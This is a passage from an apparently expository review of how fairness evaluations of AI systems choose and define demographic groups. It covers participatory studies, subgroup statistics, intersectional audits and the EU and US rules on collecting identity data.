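The second study, *I think this is fair*, let participants choose whom to protect. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 people and analysed the answers of 26. In sessions of nearly two hours, each person picked the characteristics on which the model should not discriminate, ranked them, chose a fairness measure and a tolerable gap for each, and then reconsidered the ranking.

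Researchers who use these records usually examine age, gender and foreign-worker status. The participants chose an average of six facts each, and between them chose 19 of the 20. Nobody chose the size of the loan. Gender and foreign-worker status were each chosen by 21 people, and age by 20. But 15 people also chose whether the applicant had a telephone, 12 chose the number of dependants and 10 chose the purpose of the loan. One participant called using telephone information "just nonsense". Another objected that a bank should not judge whether one person's purpose is better than another's.

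Twenty of the 26 used different measures for different facts, whereas experts often apply one measure to all of them. Counterfactual fairness was the most popular measure, chosen in 31 of the 128 pairings, and again nobody chose demographic parity. Tolerances were tight. For example, people who wanted equal error rates for foreign workers accepted an average gap of 3.2%.

Ten participants changed their priorities after working through the measures. Nine reordered their lists, mostly by moving one item, and the tenth replaced credit history with age after deciding that age "really does not matter" to whether someone repays. The changes were small, but they are a reason to distrust a one-question survey about which groups to protect. They also happened in one sitting, so we don't know what the same people would have said a month later.

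The contrast with experts is less clear than it appears, because Luo and colleagues compared their participants with experts' published work rather than giving experts the same task. Anyone asked to pick the important facts from a list of 20 may pick more than three. Practitioners interviewed by Holstein and colleagues had also said that groups should suit the problem. Luo and colleagues' participants could choose only from what a German bank had recorded, so they could not select disability or race.

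The researchers excluded four people because they cared about which information the model should use rather than how its results compared across groups. The third study, *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026), suggests that this view is common. In it, 18 people wrote their own criteria, with help from software and a researcher, in sessions that averaged 95 minutes. Of the 47 criteria, 18 were rules about the model's workings, and 12 of the 18 people wrote at least one such rule. The other criteria used existing measures (15), combined them (8) or invented new ones (6).

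Thirteen participants defined groups that the law does not list, such as people with more than two dependants or people in unskilled jobs. One wanted to protect both under-25s and over-65s, whereas researchers using these records usually protect only the young. Most tried to imagine what other people might face, but five, including an immigrant who had been refused before, drew on their own disadvantages.

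More than half of the rules about the model's workings simply banned the use of certain information, such as gender. A model can obey such a ban and still treat women worse, as COMPAS showed with race. One participant's criterion avoids this problem by requiring both that changing an applicant's gender never change the decision and that men and women be approved at the same rate. Suppose a lender ignores gender and approves only applicants with savings, who make up 60% of the men and 50% of the women. The lender meets the first requirement but not the second, because its approval rate is 10 percentage points higher for men.

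That second test is demographic parity, which nobody chose in the earlier study. Participants' preferences evidently depend on how researchers present the options, and the display in *I think this is fair* listed each measure's strengths and limitations. The three studies also share a dataset, a setting and most of their researchers, so they don't independently confirm one another. They do show that people with no training can produce usable criteria in an afternoon. Participants in the third study averaged 88.9 out of 100 on a quiz about the concepts, though they had an expert on hand to write code for any criterion the software couldn't handle.

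### Complaints that changed Wikipedia's software

*ORES* (Halfaker and Geiger, 2019) describes a system that scores Wikipedia edits by how likely they are to be damaging, so that volunteers can check the worst ones first. Soon after its release, the team heard complaints that it was biased against anonymous editors. The team took one set of edits and had the model score them as though anonymous editors had made them all, and it marked nearly every edit as damaging. Another type of model, which the team was already considering, could still distinguish good edits from bad ones in the same test, and the paper reports that the team was able to mitigate the problem.

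No legal list of protected characteristics includes anonymous editors, and the team says it probably wouldn't have noticed how badly the model treated them without this feedback. However, the feedback seems to have come from developers and researchers who used the scores. Anonymous editors are hard to recruit for a workshop, so they may have depended on others to notice the problem. The test is also stronger evidence of the old model's bias than of how much anonymous editors gained from the change.

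Editors of the Spanish Wikipedia decided what level of error they would tolerate. A volunteer had written a program, PatruBOT, that automatically undid any edit with a high enough damage score from ORES. After confused editors complained, the community collected examples of the program's mistakes, agreed that there were too many, and had an administrator block it. They didn't need permission from the team behind ORES. A program with a stricter threshold replaced PatruBOT in 2018.

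This is unusually easy on Wikipedia because its editors can inspect the software and already have the authority to shut down a program. A bank's customers can't block its fraud detector, so their complaints have to reach someone inside the bank who is willing to act on them. The earlier interviews suggest that this is far from certain.

### The people who supply the data

ORES also relied on a lot of unpaid work. Some of its models needed tens of thousands of labelled examples, and where no suitable records existed, volunteers had to label edits. These volunteers at least had a say in how the models worked, unlike many people whose work trains AI.

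Ajmani and colleagues interviewed 12 people they class as secondary stakeholders, for about an hour each. They chose three researchers, three developers, three activists and three data workers, though some had held more than one of these roles. From the interviews, they describe three typical figures: a reluctant data contributor, an activist without enough support, and a well-meaning practitioner who can't reach everyone. They also propose a ladder for judging participation, in which people first need information, then a real opportunity to refuse, and finally some power over the outcome.

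Several interviewees had little say over their contribution to AI systems. "Fiona" worked as a content moderator without realising that she was helping to train one. The company had told her the job might be slightly challenging, but she ended up watching videos of atrocities from a war in her home country. "Sabrina", a volunteer moderator, knew that AI companies used her online community's posts, but she could avoid contributing only by leaving the community. "Falen", by contrast, was glad to label therapy sessions for a mental-health company, which let her exchange any session that was too distressing.

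Ajmani and colleagues recruited through researchers' chat groups, campaigners' mailing lists and moderators' forums, so we can't tell from the interviews how common such experiences are. The interviews matter here because a fairness evaluation can leave these people out entirely. Its test data may come from workers like Fiona, but comparing error rates between groups of users will never reveal what happened to her.

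Paying participants answers part of the objection about labour. In one study, the Glasgow researchers gave £15 vouchers for sessions of nearly two hours. That is about £8 an hour, which is modest for help with decisions that companies pay experts to make. But Fiona was paid and still lacked information and a way to refuse. Volunteers may reasonably work for nothing on a project they help to govern. The objection is strongest when people have no say in the result of their work and a company profits from it.

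### Token participation

Critics have a harsher complaint, which is that participation often changes nothing. Delgado and colleagues examined 80 research papers on projects that described themselves as participatory and interviewed 12 of the researchers and practitioners behind them. The projects gave people plenty of influence over screens and explanations and very little over anything else:

| What participants could do | Projects (of 80) |
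|---|---|
| Influence the user interface | 80 |
| Help shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Give input on the model, such as its features or decision thresholds | 8 |
| Take part more than once | 18 |
| Take part throughout the project | 3 |
| Rule out the use of AI | 0 |

The zero is partly due to the search, because Delgado and colleagues looked for papers that described the design of an AI system. A community that talked its researchers out of building one would not have produced such a paper. The other rows are harder to discount. If anything, research projects probably allow more participation than companies do, since few firms in the survey by Kallina and colleagues had involved the public at all.

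Practitioners cited time constraints to defend limited participation. One said that "participatory" often means two hours in practice, which was still better than nothing. The same person argued that full participation would mean people coming to the office every day to make every decision, leaving them no life of their own. Nobody had proposed anything so demanding, and Delgado and colleagues call it a straw man.

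Some evidence supports the claim that two hours is better than nothing when the task is to name groups. The Stanford interviews took no more than an hour each, and interviewees raised limited English, which the published studies had missed. Setting a tolerable gap is harder. In *I think this is fair*, people needed an average of 55 minutes just to match measures and tolerances to the facts they had chosen, and nine of them still said the measures took a lot of time and effort to understand. Two hours can also be worse than nothing if the company ignores the answers and then advertises that it consulted the community, which critics call "participation-washing".

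A project in Los Angeles suggests that affected people can contribute much more than answers to a token survey, even without full control. CESTTRR's *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (2023) describes three years of work on the questionnaire that the city's homelessness agencies used to rank people for housing by vulnerability. A community advisory board of 20 people, most of whom had been homeless, met the researchers regularly. The board helped decide what "vulnerable" should mean, and the project settled on the risk of events such as hospital stays, jail and death. Community members objected that the researchers' first model was too short and left out important subjects, so the researchers revised it. Board members also rewrote questions that were unclear or likely to revive trauma, and voted on the wording.

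The final version had 19 questions, down from 35 in the old one, and the 49 clients who tried it were comfortable with the wording. Some of the board's influence may have had drawbacks. Time in jail, for instance, reflects whom the police arrest as well as who is vulnerable. The board also had no power over the supply of housing, and the report stresses that ranking people fairly does not guarantee that homes go to them fairly. The report recommends the new questionnaire but leaves adoption to the agencies. According to *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025), the Los Angeles homelessness authority has changed how it administers and uses the old questionnaire in response to evidence of racial bias. This falls short of adopting the board's version.

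### Who takes part and who wins the argument

Even a panel with real power may not represent the right people. In *I think this is fair*, 29 of the 30 recruits had a university degree and only one was over 50. In the third Glasgow study, 12 of the 18 had previously had a loan approved. Stanford found its patients through a hospital partnership programme, whose members probably have more time and confidence than most patients. One researcher admitted to Delgado and colleagues that their own project had started with people who were easy to contact and left out those it was meant to benefit.

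How representative a panel needs to be depends on what it is deciding. One unrepresentative patient can name a group that everyone else has missed, and if she is wrong, a test will show no gap and little harm is done. Representativeness matters more when a panel decides that a gap of 10 points is acceptable, because the people who would live with that gap may disagree, and test results can't settle the disagreement. A team with a small budget could reasonably let anyone suggest groups and save careful recruitment for choosing measures and tolerances. It would still miss groups that nobody on any panel belongs to or knows about.

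Participants also disagree with one another. After the individual sessions in *EARN Fairness*, the researchers sorted people into three teams with deliberately mixed preferences and asked each team to agree on a measure. The first team split three to three in a vote between conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness. It decided to use conditional statistical parity for groups and counterfactual fairness for individuals who complained. Members of the second team took turns explaining their choices, but persuaded nobody and failed to reach a unanimous vote. A few members dominated the third team's debate. The second and third teams also ended up combining measures, although the third put counterfactual fairness first.

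Agreement is therefore possible, but it was easier for these teams because no banker was present to object to the cost and nobody stood to lose a loan. Combining measures is also an easy compromise when nobody has to apply them. A lender that had to satisfy all of them might find that it couldn't, and someone would have to decide which to give up. The disagreement in the real fraud-detection team is probably a better guide to what happens when money is involved.

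Voting is especially risky when participants are choosing which groups to protect. The first team agreed to drop minority preferences, which does little harm when choosing between two formulas. But if 18 bank customers voted on groups, a lone immigrant's concern could lose 17 to 1. The evaluation would then overlook a small group because the majority outweighs it, as happens with an overall accuracy score. Letting any participant add a group, and voting only on how to measure the gaps, would avoid this.

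Developers of a system with millions of users can't hold a workshop for each of them, and the practitioners whom Ajmani and colleagues interviewed doubted that their methods for informing people and asking for their consent would work at that scale. Some projects use stand-ins instead. One researcher in the review by Delgado and colleagues had participants train models that then voted on their behalf, because volunteers could not vote a hundred times a day. Others have tried using language models to imitate the people they would otherwise ask. Such a model can repeat only what someone has already written down, so it seems least likely to help with an overlooked group.

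Choosing groups takes far fewer decisions than running a system. Stanford's 20 interviews and two focus groups covered three tools, and a hospital could repeat them whenever a tool changed substantially. Where communities differ, each can decide for itself. Dutch Wikipedia's editors at first rejected a model for rating articles, partly because their standards differed from the English site's. They agreed to a trial after learning that the model could be trained on their own ratings and that nobody would have to use it. The ORES team made such arrangements for many languages with at most three paid staff and three volunteers, although it rarely worked on more than two requests at once.

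## How the choice of grouping changes the result

The choice of groups can change whether an evaluation finds a system fair, even if the system stays the same. Researchers can test for this by recalculating the gap between groups under a different grouping, using the same people and predictions.

The best-known demonstration that the choice of grouping changes the result is Gender Shades, a 2018 study of products that guess gender from photographs. Gender Shades tested the products on 1,270 faces, and IBM's was wrong about 12.1% of them. Its error rate was 20.3% for women and 5.6% for men, a gap of 14.7 percentage points. Dividing the same faces by skin tone gave error rates of 22.4% for darker-skinned people and 3.2% for lighter-skinned people, a gap of 19.2 points. Dividing them by both gender and skin tone gave 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.3% for lighter-skinned men, a gap of 34.4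 points.

Part of that growth follows from arithmetic. The error rate for women is an average of the rates for darker- and lighter-skinned women, so at least one of those rates must be as high as the average. Splitting groups can therefore never shrink the largest gap, and random variation will nearly always widen it a little. The split was more useful for showing where the errors were. Lighter-skinned women had an error rate of 7.1%, so the high error rate for women came mostly from errors on darker-skinned women.

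### Splitting a broad racial label

Most US health records hold only broad racial labels, so a patient from India and a patient from China both appear as "Asian". In *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) used data from a Boston emergency department where patients could choose a more specific group. The data covered about 418,000 visits and divided four broad groups (white, Black, Hispanic or Latino, and Asian) into 26 specific ones. The models they studied predicted three outcomes: admission to hospital, death or a move to intensive care, and a return visit within 72 hours.

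The researchers measured how much performance varied between the four broad groups and how much it varied, on average, inside them. They made 12 comparisons, using four performance measures for each of three outcomes. The variation inside the broad groups was larger in nine of them, sometimes more than twice as large. Small groups give noisier figures, which alone could produce this pattern, so the researchers cut the broad groups' samples to about the size of the specific groups' samples and repeated the comparisons. The variation inside the broad groups was still larger in the same nine.

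The dataset's broad "white" label hides several groups, including Brazilian patients. The hospital admits Brazilian patients less often than white patients as a whole. The model missed a larger share of those who needed admission, but it also gave fewer false alarms.

The result also depends on the measure. In all 12 combinations of outcome and broad group, at least one specific group had a false positive rate significantly different from its broad group's. For the AUC, this happened in only six of the 12. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random person who has the outcome above a random person who does not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Some of the hidden gaps therefore seem to come from differences in how often each group is ill enough to be admitted, and fewer from the model ranking a group's patients badly.

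All the data came from one hospital, so the figures for Brazilians in Boston may not apply elsewhere. Also, 92% of white patients and 83% of Black patients gave only the broad label, so the study had to treat those patients as specific groups.

Finer group labels help less reliably in training a model than in testing one. In *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022) trained six algorithms, five of them designed to reduce gaps between groups, on Californian census data. They used the same people each time but treated "Asian Pacific Islander" as one group, as two, or as more than ten, such as Hmong, Cambodian and Japanese. They then tested every resulting model on the most specific groups.

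Training on the same labels as the test often did not work best. In a task predicting who travels more than 20 minutes to work, an algorithm trained with two groups had the smallest gap. Among people who did travel that long, its average score differed by only 0.03 between the best- and worst-served specific groups. An algorithm that trains on very small groups may learn chance patterns in the data. Wang and colleagues recommend choosing training labels by experiment but evaluating at the finest level available, with error bars and with results for the larger group alongside. Evaluating only one combined group would have hidden all of these differences.

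### Five definitions of a migrant

An evaluator can also change who counts as a member of a group without splitting the group. European censuses rarely record race, and use nationality, country of birth or parents' origins instead. *Ethnic Classifications in Algorithmic Fairness* (Jaime and Kern, 2024) applied five such definitions to the same predictions about people in a large German survey. The models never used the definitions as inputs. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of positive cases and the share of negative cases that a model gets right. Guessing scores 50%.

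| Who belongs to the group | People in survey | High income | Unemployed | Private health insurance | Repaying a loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone tested | | 78.0% | 83.9% | 72.4% | 58.2% |
| People who migrated themselves | 8,154 | 71.6% | 73.4% | 64.1% | 54.0% |
| Migrants and migrants' children | 9,985 | 74.0% | 75.5% | 66.8% | 55.2% |
| People without German nationality | 6,401 | 69.8% | 69.4% | 60.0% | 52.4% |
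| People with a first or second citizenship that is not German | 7,423 | 71.8% | 72.3% | 65.6% | 53.3% |
| People the survey recruited through its migrant samples | 7,259 | 74.6% | 73.2% | 67.2% | 50.0% |

The models do worse for the minority under every definition, so an evaluator would notice a problem with any of them, but the size of the gap depends on the definition. In the income task, the group falls short of the overall figure by 3.4 points under the last definition and by 8.2 points under the nationality definition. Switching from the last definition to nationality doubled the gap on some of the fairness measures that Jaime and Kern calculated. No definition was the most sensitive in every task. Nationality gave the lowest accuracy in three tasks, but the loan model did worst on people from the migrant samples, for whom it was no better than guessing.

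These differences arose even though the groups overlap heavily. All five definitions include the same 5,246 people. Another 891 count as migrants only because a parent migrated, and an evaluator who used nationality would put them in the comparison group.

Jaime and Kern suggest matching the definition to how people become disadvantaged. Nationality may suit services that treat non-citizens differently, while a broader definition may suit decisions in which someone reacts to a name, a religion or an accent. This is sensible, though their experiment measured errors, not their causes. Publishing results under two or three definitions would make it harder to pick whichever gives the smallest gap, and would take little extra work when the survey or customer record already contains the answers.

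### A breast-screening system that did worse on certain images

Sometimes the most informative groups are not demographic. Brown-Mulry, Isaac and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance of a Commercial Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Model*, tested a system called INSIGHT DBT, which looks for cancer in three-dimensional breast scans. They ran it on 163,449 past screening exams from four hospitals in the Emory network in the United States, of which 1,368 had led to a cancer diagnosis. These are some of the results, where recall is the share of cancers that the system flagged:

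| Exams | Cancers | AUC | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,368 | 0.91 | 73% | 7% |
| Black women | 653 | 0.91 | 71% | 7% |
| White women | 619 | 0.92 | 77% | 7% |
| Asian women | 61 | 0.88 | 69% | 8% |
| Hispanic or Latina women | 27 | 0.87 | 70% | 7% |
| Women under 50 | 182 | 0.93 | 71% | 5% |
| Women of 75 or over | 188 | 0.91 | 81% | 12% |
| Extremely dense breasts | 51 | 0.87 | 62% | 7% |
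| Scans showing a mass | 236 | 0.93 | 85% | 13% |
| Scans showing calcifications | 627 | 0.80 | 66% | 18% |
| Invasive cancers | 914 | 0.94 | 83% | |
| Non-invasive cancers | 454 | 0.85 | 55% | |

Brown-Mulry and colleagues concluded that the system was robust across race, ethnicity and age because the AUCs did not differ significantly. But the system did much worse on non-invasive cancers, of which it missed 45%, and on scans with calcifications, which are small deposits of calcium. A third of the cancers were non-invasive, and nearly half appeared on scans with calcifications. Brown-Mulry and colleagues report the same pattern in the 2026 version of the study in *Nature Communications*, which covers 167,860 exams.

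Some of these groups are more useful to a radiologist than others. Density and calcifications are visible on the scan, so a radiologist can use those results to judge when to distrust the system. The results for invasive cancers can't be used this way, because nobody knows whether a cancer is invasive until after a biopsy. The researchers also suspect that some of the weakness on calcifications comes from three-dimensional imaging itself, which would affect other products too.

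The finding of even performance depends on using the AUC. At the maker's chosen cut-off, the system gave a false alarm on 12% of cancer-free exams of women aged 75 or over, compared with 5% for women under 50. It also caught 77% of white women's cancers and 71% of Black women's. The standard error of that 6-point difference is about 2.5 points, so the difference would be statistically significant (p ≈ 0.01) if it were the only comparison in the study. Because the study made dozens of comparisons, the difference is only a reason to collect more data. Lunit, which makes the system, helped fund the study and employed some of its authors.

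Even a firm result for one product does not reliably predict the result for another. A study of a different product, ProFound AI 3.0, used scans from 4,855 women without cancer. False alarms were 50% more likely for Black women and 30% less likely for Asian women than for white women, according to *Study of Mammography AI Software*, a news report in Diagnostic Imaging. Age also affected false alarms, according to a press release from RSNA (2024), the radiology society whose journal published the study.

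### The statistical cost of 288 groups

If finer groups can reveal more, an evaluator may want to combine every factor on record. Two sexes, six racial groups, four age bands, two disability statuses and three languages make

2 × 6 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 288

combinations, or cells. Ten thousand people spread evenly would put about 35 in each. If the system is wrong 10% of the time, the standard error of the rate measured in one cell is

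√(0.10 × 0.90 / 35) ≈ 0.05,

or 5 percentage points. A cell with a true error rate of 10% could easily show anything from 0% to 20%. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take 225 people per cell, or 64,800 altogether.

People are spread unevenly across groups, so the cells that matter most may be almost empty. Suppose that 1% of the ten thousand are Native American, half of those are women, a fifth of the women are over 65, and three in ten of the older women are disabled. That leaves three people in the cell, and grouping by language as well could divide them further.

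Testing so many cells also produces false alarms. At the usual 5% threshold, 288 tests would give an average of

288 × 0.05 = 14.4

significant results even if the system worked equally well for everyone. Movva and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here that gives about 0.00017, and a cell of 35 people would need 12 errors, a rate of 34%, to stand out from the average of 10%. Now suppose that the system really is wrong about 20% of the people in one cell, twice the average. That cell would reach 12 errors only about 3% of the time. An evaluator with this dataset must either accept a list made up largely of false alarms or miss most of the real problems.

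The same problem arises with much shorter lists. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) reports differences between pairs of age bands, several with p-values between 0.02 and 0.04. Six age bands make 15 pairs, and the Bonferroni threshold for 15 tests is about 0.003. If these p-values are uncorrected, those differences would not be significant at that threshold, but the difference between women under 40 and women in their forties (p = 0.002) would be.

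The absence of a significant gap is equally weak evidence when groups are small. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* reports no notable differences across the subgroups tested, but 25 of the 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 positive cases. One remedy is to require evidence that the system performs well enough in each group. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested whether the AI could be shown to be at most 5 points worse than a human reader in each group. In the most deprived tenth of areas, the AI's recall was 7 points better than the human's, yet it failed the test because there were so few cancers that the true difference could have been anywhere from 10 points worse to 24 points better. The failure meant that there was too little data to tell whether the AI met the standard, and saying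 so is more honest than reporting no difference.

An evaluator can avoid some of this problem by choosing a few cells before looking at the results, such as groups that patients or clinicians have named. Surveys can also help with the choice. *Quantifying the Cross-sectoral Intersecting Discrepancies within Multiple Groups Using Latent Class Analysis* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sorted people from minority ethnic groups in Britain by their answers about health, energy and housing services. Chinese respondents differed from the other groups in both England and Scotland. In England, 30% of them worried about their English when contacting a doctor online. The study compared people's circumstances, not any system's errors, but it suggests that a British evaluator who can make only one split within the "minority ethnic" group should separate Chinese users from the rest.

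### Borrowing strength from similar groups

Partial pooling is a statistical method that makes better use of small cells. It estimates each cell's error rate as a compromise between the cell's own data and the rate for everyone. In its simplest form,

estimate = w × (cell's own rate) + (1 − w) × (overall rate), where w = V / (V + s²).

V is the variance of the true rates across cells, which the evaluator estimates from all the data, and s is the standard error of the cell's own rate. Suppose that true rates typically lie about 3 percentage points from the average of 10%, so V is 0.03², or 0.0009. If the system is wrong about 8 of the 35 people in a cell, the cell's own rate is 23%, the weight w is about 0.26, and the estimate is 13%. With 350 people and the same rate, w would be about 0.78 and the estimate 20%. The method gives more weight to a cell's own rate as the cell's data grow, and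 it makes extreme false alarms in tiny cells much rarer.

Fuller versions adjust a cell's estimate using the rates for overlapping groups instead of the rate for everyone. The estimate for older disabled women, for instance, would move towards a prediction based on the rates for older people, disabled people and women. But if a system fails only on one small combination, pooling would treat much of that failure as noise.

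Whether related groups are similar enough to pool depends on the task. Wang and colleagues trained models on one group at a time, always with the same number of people, and tested each model on Black women. The choice of training group made little difference for predicting income. For travel time, the AUC was 0.67 after training on Black women, 0.64 on Black men, 0.63 on white women and 0.59 on white men. A mixture of data from Black men and white women worked nearly as well as data from Black women for predicting public health insurance coverage, but not for travel time. These experiments concern training a model, whereas partial pooling estimates a model's errors, but both rely on the assumption that related groups are alike. An evaluator should check that assumption before reporting only pooled figures. Publishing each cell's own rate and sample size beside the pooled estimate would let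 readers see how much pooling had changed the rate.

### Searching for badly served groups

The evaluations described so far all start from a list of groups that someone wrote. A program can instead search for groups that a system treats badly, including some that nobody would think to list.

One reason to search for disparities among combined groups, such as Black women, is that a system can pass every test on single factors, such as race or gender. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants in each of four groups and approves all the Black men and white women but none of the Black women or white men. The approval rate is 50% for Black people, white people, men and women. Kearns and colleagues named this problem in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017), after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party.

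Checking every combination by hand soon becomes impractical. The five factors above make 288 cells, but they make 1,259 groups if the evaluator may leave some factors out, as in "older women". Ten yes-or-no characteristics make 59,048. Kearns and colleagues therefore define fairness over a whole class of groups, such as every group that a certain kind of rule can pick out. Their version of demographic parity requires that, for every group in the class,

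(group's share of the population) × |overall approval rate − group's approval rate| ≤ γ,

where γ is a small tolerance. For false positives, the same condition applies to people whose true outcome is negative.

To search for a violation, the auditor trains a second model to predict the first one's decisions from people's characteristics. Suppose the lender approves half of all applicants. If a rule such as "Black and female" predicts rejection noticeably better than a coin toss, the auditor has found a group that the lender rejects unusually often. Kearns and colleagues proved that this search is as hard as weak agnostic learning, the problem of finding a rule that beats guessing whenever the class of rules being searched contains a good enough one. No known fast method always works, but ordinary machine-learning methods often do well in practice.

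The same search can help repair a system. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes a procedure in which one program adjusts the system to be as accurate as possible, another finds the group with the worst violation, and the first adjusts the system again. The survey also cites 2019 experiments in which common methods for removing gaps on single factors often left substantial gaps for intersectional groups.

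Wang and colleagues object that multiplying by a group's share of the population gives the least weight to under-represented people. For example, a 2-point gap for 40% of people (0.008) ranks above a 50-point gap for 1% of people (0.005). The text-prediction team's formula, which multiplied harm by a group's share of users, had the same effect. Here, the weighting also has some statistical justification, because a dataset can't give reliable figures for every tiny group that a rule might pick out. An auditor who cares about small groups could set a minimum group size and then rank groups by the gap alone.

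Multicalibration applies a similar idea to risk scores. A score is calibrated if, among the people to whom it gives a 20% risk, about 20% turn out to have the outcome. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, who proposed multicalibration in 2018, asked for this to hold inside every group in a large class and not only on average. For each group and each score v, the condition is roughly

|average outcome among members who score v − v| ≤ α,

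where α is another small tolerance. The search looks for a group and a score that break it. For example, it might find that 35% of older women with a score of 20% return to hospital. The algorithm raises those women's scores and searches again until it finds no more violations. Each correction makes the scores more accurate overall, so the process has to end.

Multicalibrated scores can still lead to unequal errors. In the earlier fraud example, older people had twice the rate of false alarms on honest transfers, even though the risk estimates were exact. An evaluator who cares about false alarms therefore has to search for gaps in the false alarm rate itself.

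### Confirming what a search finds

Searching for the group with the highest error rate tends to overstate that rate. If the true error rate were 10% in every one of the 288 cells, the worst cell would still typically have 9 errors among its 35 people, a rate of 26%, by chance alone. In a new sample of 35 people from the same cell, the rate would most likely fall back to around 10%.

The usual safeguard is to search one part of the data for a group, then test that group once on another part not used in the search. Because this is a single test, the ordinary 5% threshold applies. Splitting the data leaves a smaller sample for each step, and the second part no longer provides an independent test once the evaluator has used it to choose among several candidate groups.

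Ren, Győrffy-Kerekes and colleagues (2026), in *Local Discrimination of Binary Classifiers via Localized AUC Functional*, applied this plan to PREVENT, a model of heart-disease risk that US guidelines use. Using health survey data on 17,748 Americans, they calculated a separate AUC for each person in the search part, giving more weight to people similar to that person. Someone who differs by an average of 10% across the recorded characteristics gets a weight of 0.9¹⁵, or about 0.21, while someone who differs by 30% gets about 0.005. They then trained a second model to identify which characteristics went with a low AUC, and used it to divide new people into a half for whom PREVENT should work well and a half for whom it should work badly. Education, age, sex, smoking and high blood pressure mattered most.

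Among Americans whom the researchers had kept out of the search, the AUC was 0.88 in one half and 0.78 in the other. The 0.78 needs checking because it lies outside the interval printed beside it, 0.69 to 0.77. When the researchers divided 355,122 people in UK Biobank, a British health study, in the same way, the AUCs were 0.76 and 0.71, a gap about half as large. The abstract does not make clear which half had the higher AUC. If it was the half with the lower AUC in the United States, the finding did not replicate.

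A gap between groups that also appears in new data may still not reflect a weakness in the model. Age strongly affects the risk of heart disease, so ranking people of nearly the same age by risk is harder than ranking a mixture of young and old. A group with a narrow age range can therefore have a low AUC even if the model is equally good for everyone. Ren and colleagues provide tests to help separate such effects from a real weakness.

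Groups found by a search may also mean nothing to the people in them. A search might find that a model performs worse for applicants aged 43 to 51 who have two dependants and no telephone, although they share no history that would explain the difference. The developer can still fix the model for this group. But if these characteristics are only a rough proxy for another trait, such as being a recent immigrant, the fix will miss many of the people who need it.

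Comparing a discovered group with outside data can show which demographic traits are common in it. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), a search sorted students into clusters without any record of their origins. National statistics then showed large differences between the clusters in the share of students with a non-European migration background. University students, younger students and those living far from their parents were less likely to have such a background, so a profile based on these details could treat migrants' children differently without mentioning migration.

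## Why identity data is missing

The Dutch auditors turned to national statistics because they had no record of students' origins. Evaluators often lack group labels like these, for four main reasons. The law may forbid or discourage collecting them, a company may choose not to collect them, people may decline to answer, or the records may be wrong. Fixing one problem can leave the others in place. For example, if a new law lets companies ask customers about their ethnicity, customers may still decline to answer.

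### What European law permits

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data* lists data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. It also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. The European Commission's plain-language list does not include gender or age. A company can therefore compare men with women under the ordinary rules for personal data, but needs one of the exceptions to compare ethnic groups.

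Explicit consent is one such justification. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, added another. It let the provider of a high-risk system, the organisation that develops it, process special categories of data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Many hiring and lending systems count as high-risk. The exception did not cover deployers, the organisations that use a system, so a bank that bought a credit model could not use the exception to test the model on its own customers.

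In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, deleted Article 10(5) and replaced it with a new Article 4a. The new article extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. Anyone who uses it must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to find and correct the bias.
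- Technical limits prevent reuse of the data, and the organisation protects them with up-to-date security, including replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data, and the organisation documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
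- Its records explain why it needed these data and why no others would do.

Many evaluations should be able to meet the first condition, since a bank can't learn how it treats real applicants by testing on synthetic ones. The deletion rule is more awkward, because a bank that corrects a gap and deletes the labels will have to ask people for them again to find out whether the gap has returned.

In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities urged keeping the "strictly necessary" standard, according to the National Law Review. Law firm commentary on Mondaq describes the final agreement as reinstating it.

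Companies can already use Article 4a, but the duties on high-risk systems, including the duty to look for bias, will not apply until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. For everyone else, Article 4a expressly creates no obligation to look for bias. A company that would rather not know about its gaps can choose not to use the permission. A second omnibus, which would amend the GDPR, was still going through the legislature at the start of July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

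### Mortgages and other loans in the United States

American lenders generally may not ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, under *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency. For loans secured by the applicant's home, however, lenders must collect some of this information so that regulators can monitor them. A bank may therefore have to ask a customer's race when she borrows to buy a house but be forbidden to ask when she borrows to buy a car, although the law protects her from discrimination in both cases. In February 2026, the CFPB sought to extend the main mortgage data collection (CFPB, 2026).

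The ban makes it harder for a loan officer to discriminate on purpose, but it also removes the labels that an evaluator would need to find a gap like the one in COMPAS.

Lenders have one way round it, a voluntary "self-test" of their own compliance. A lender that asks for this purpose must tell applicants that:

- they don't have to answer
- the lender wants the information to monitor its compliance with the credit discrimination law
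- the law forbids it to discriminate because of an answer or a refusal
- where applicable, it will record some details from their appearance or surname if they don't provide them.

The last of these can put self-identification and a stranger's guess in the same column, although the two suit different questions.

Identity data is easier to get for hiring, as it is for mortgages, than for car loans. Employers with at least 100 workers must report the race and sex of their workers to the EEOC each year on the EEO-1 form. Evaluators of hiring software can often get race and sex labels because employers already need them for this report.

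### Federal changes since 2025

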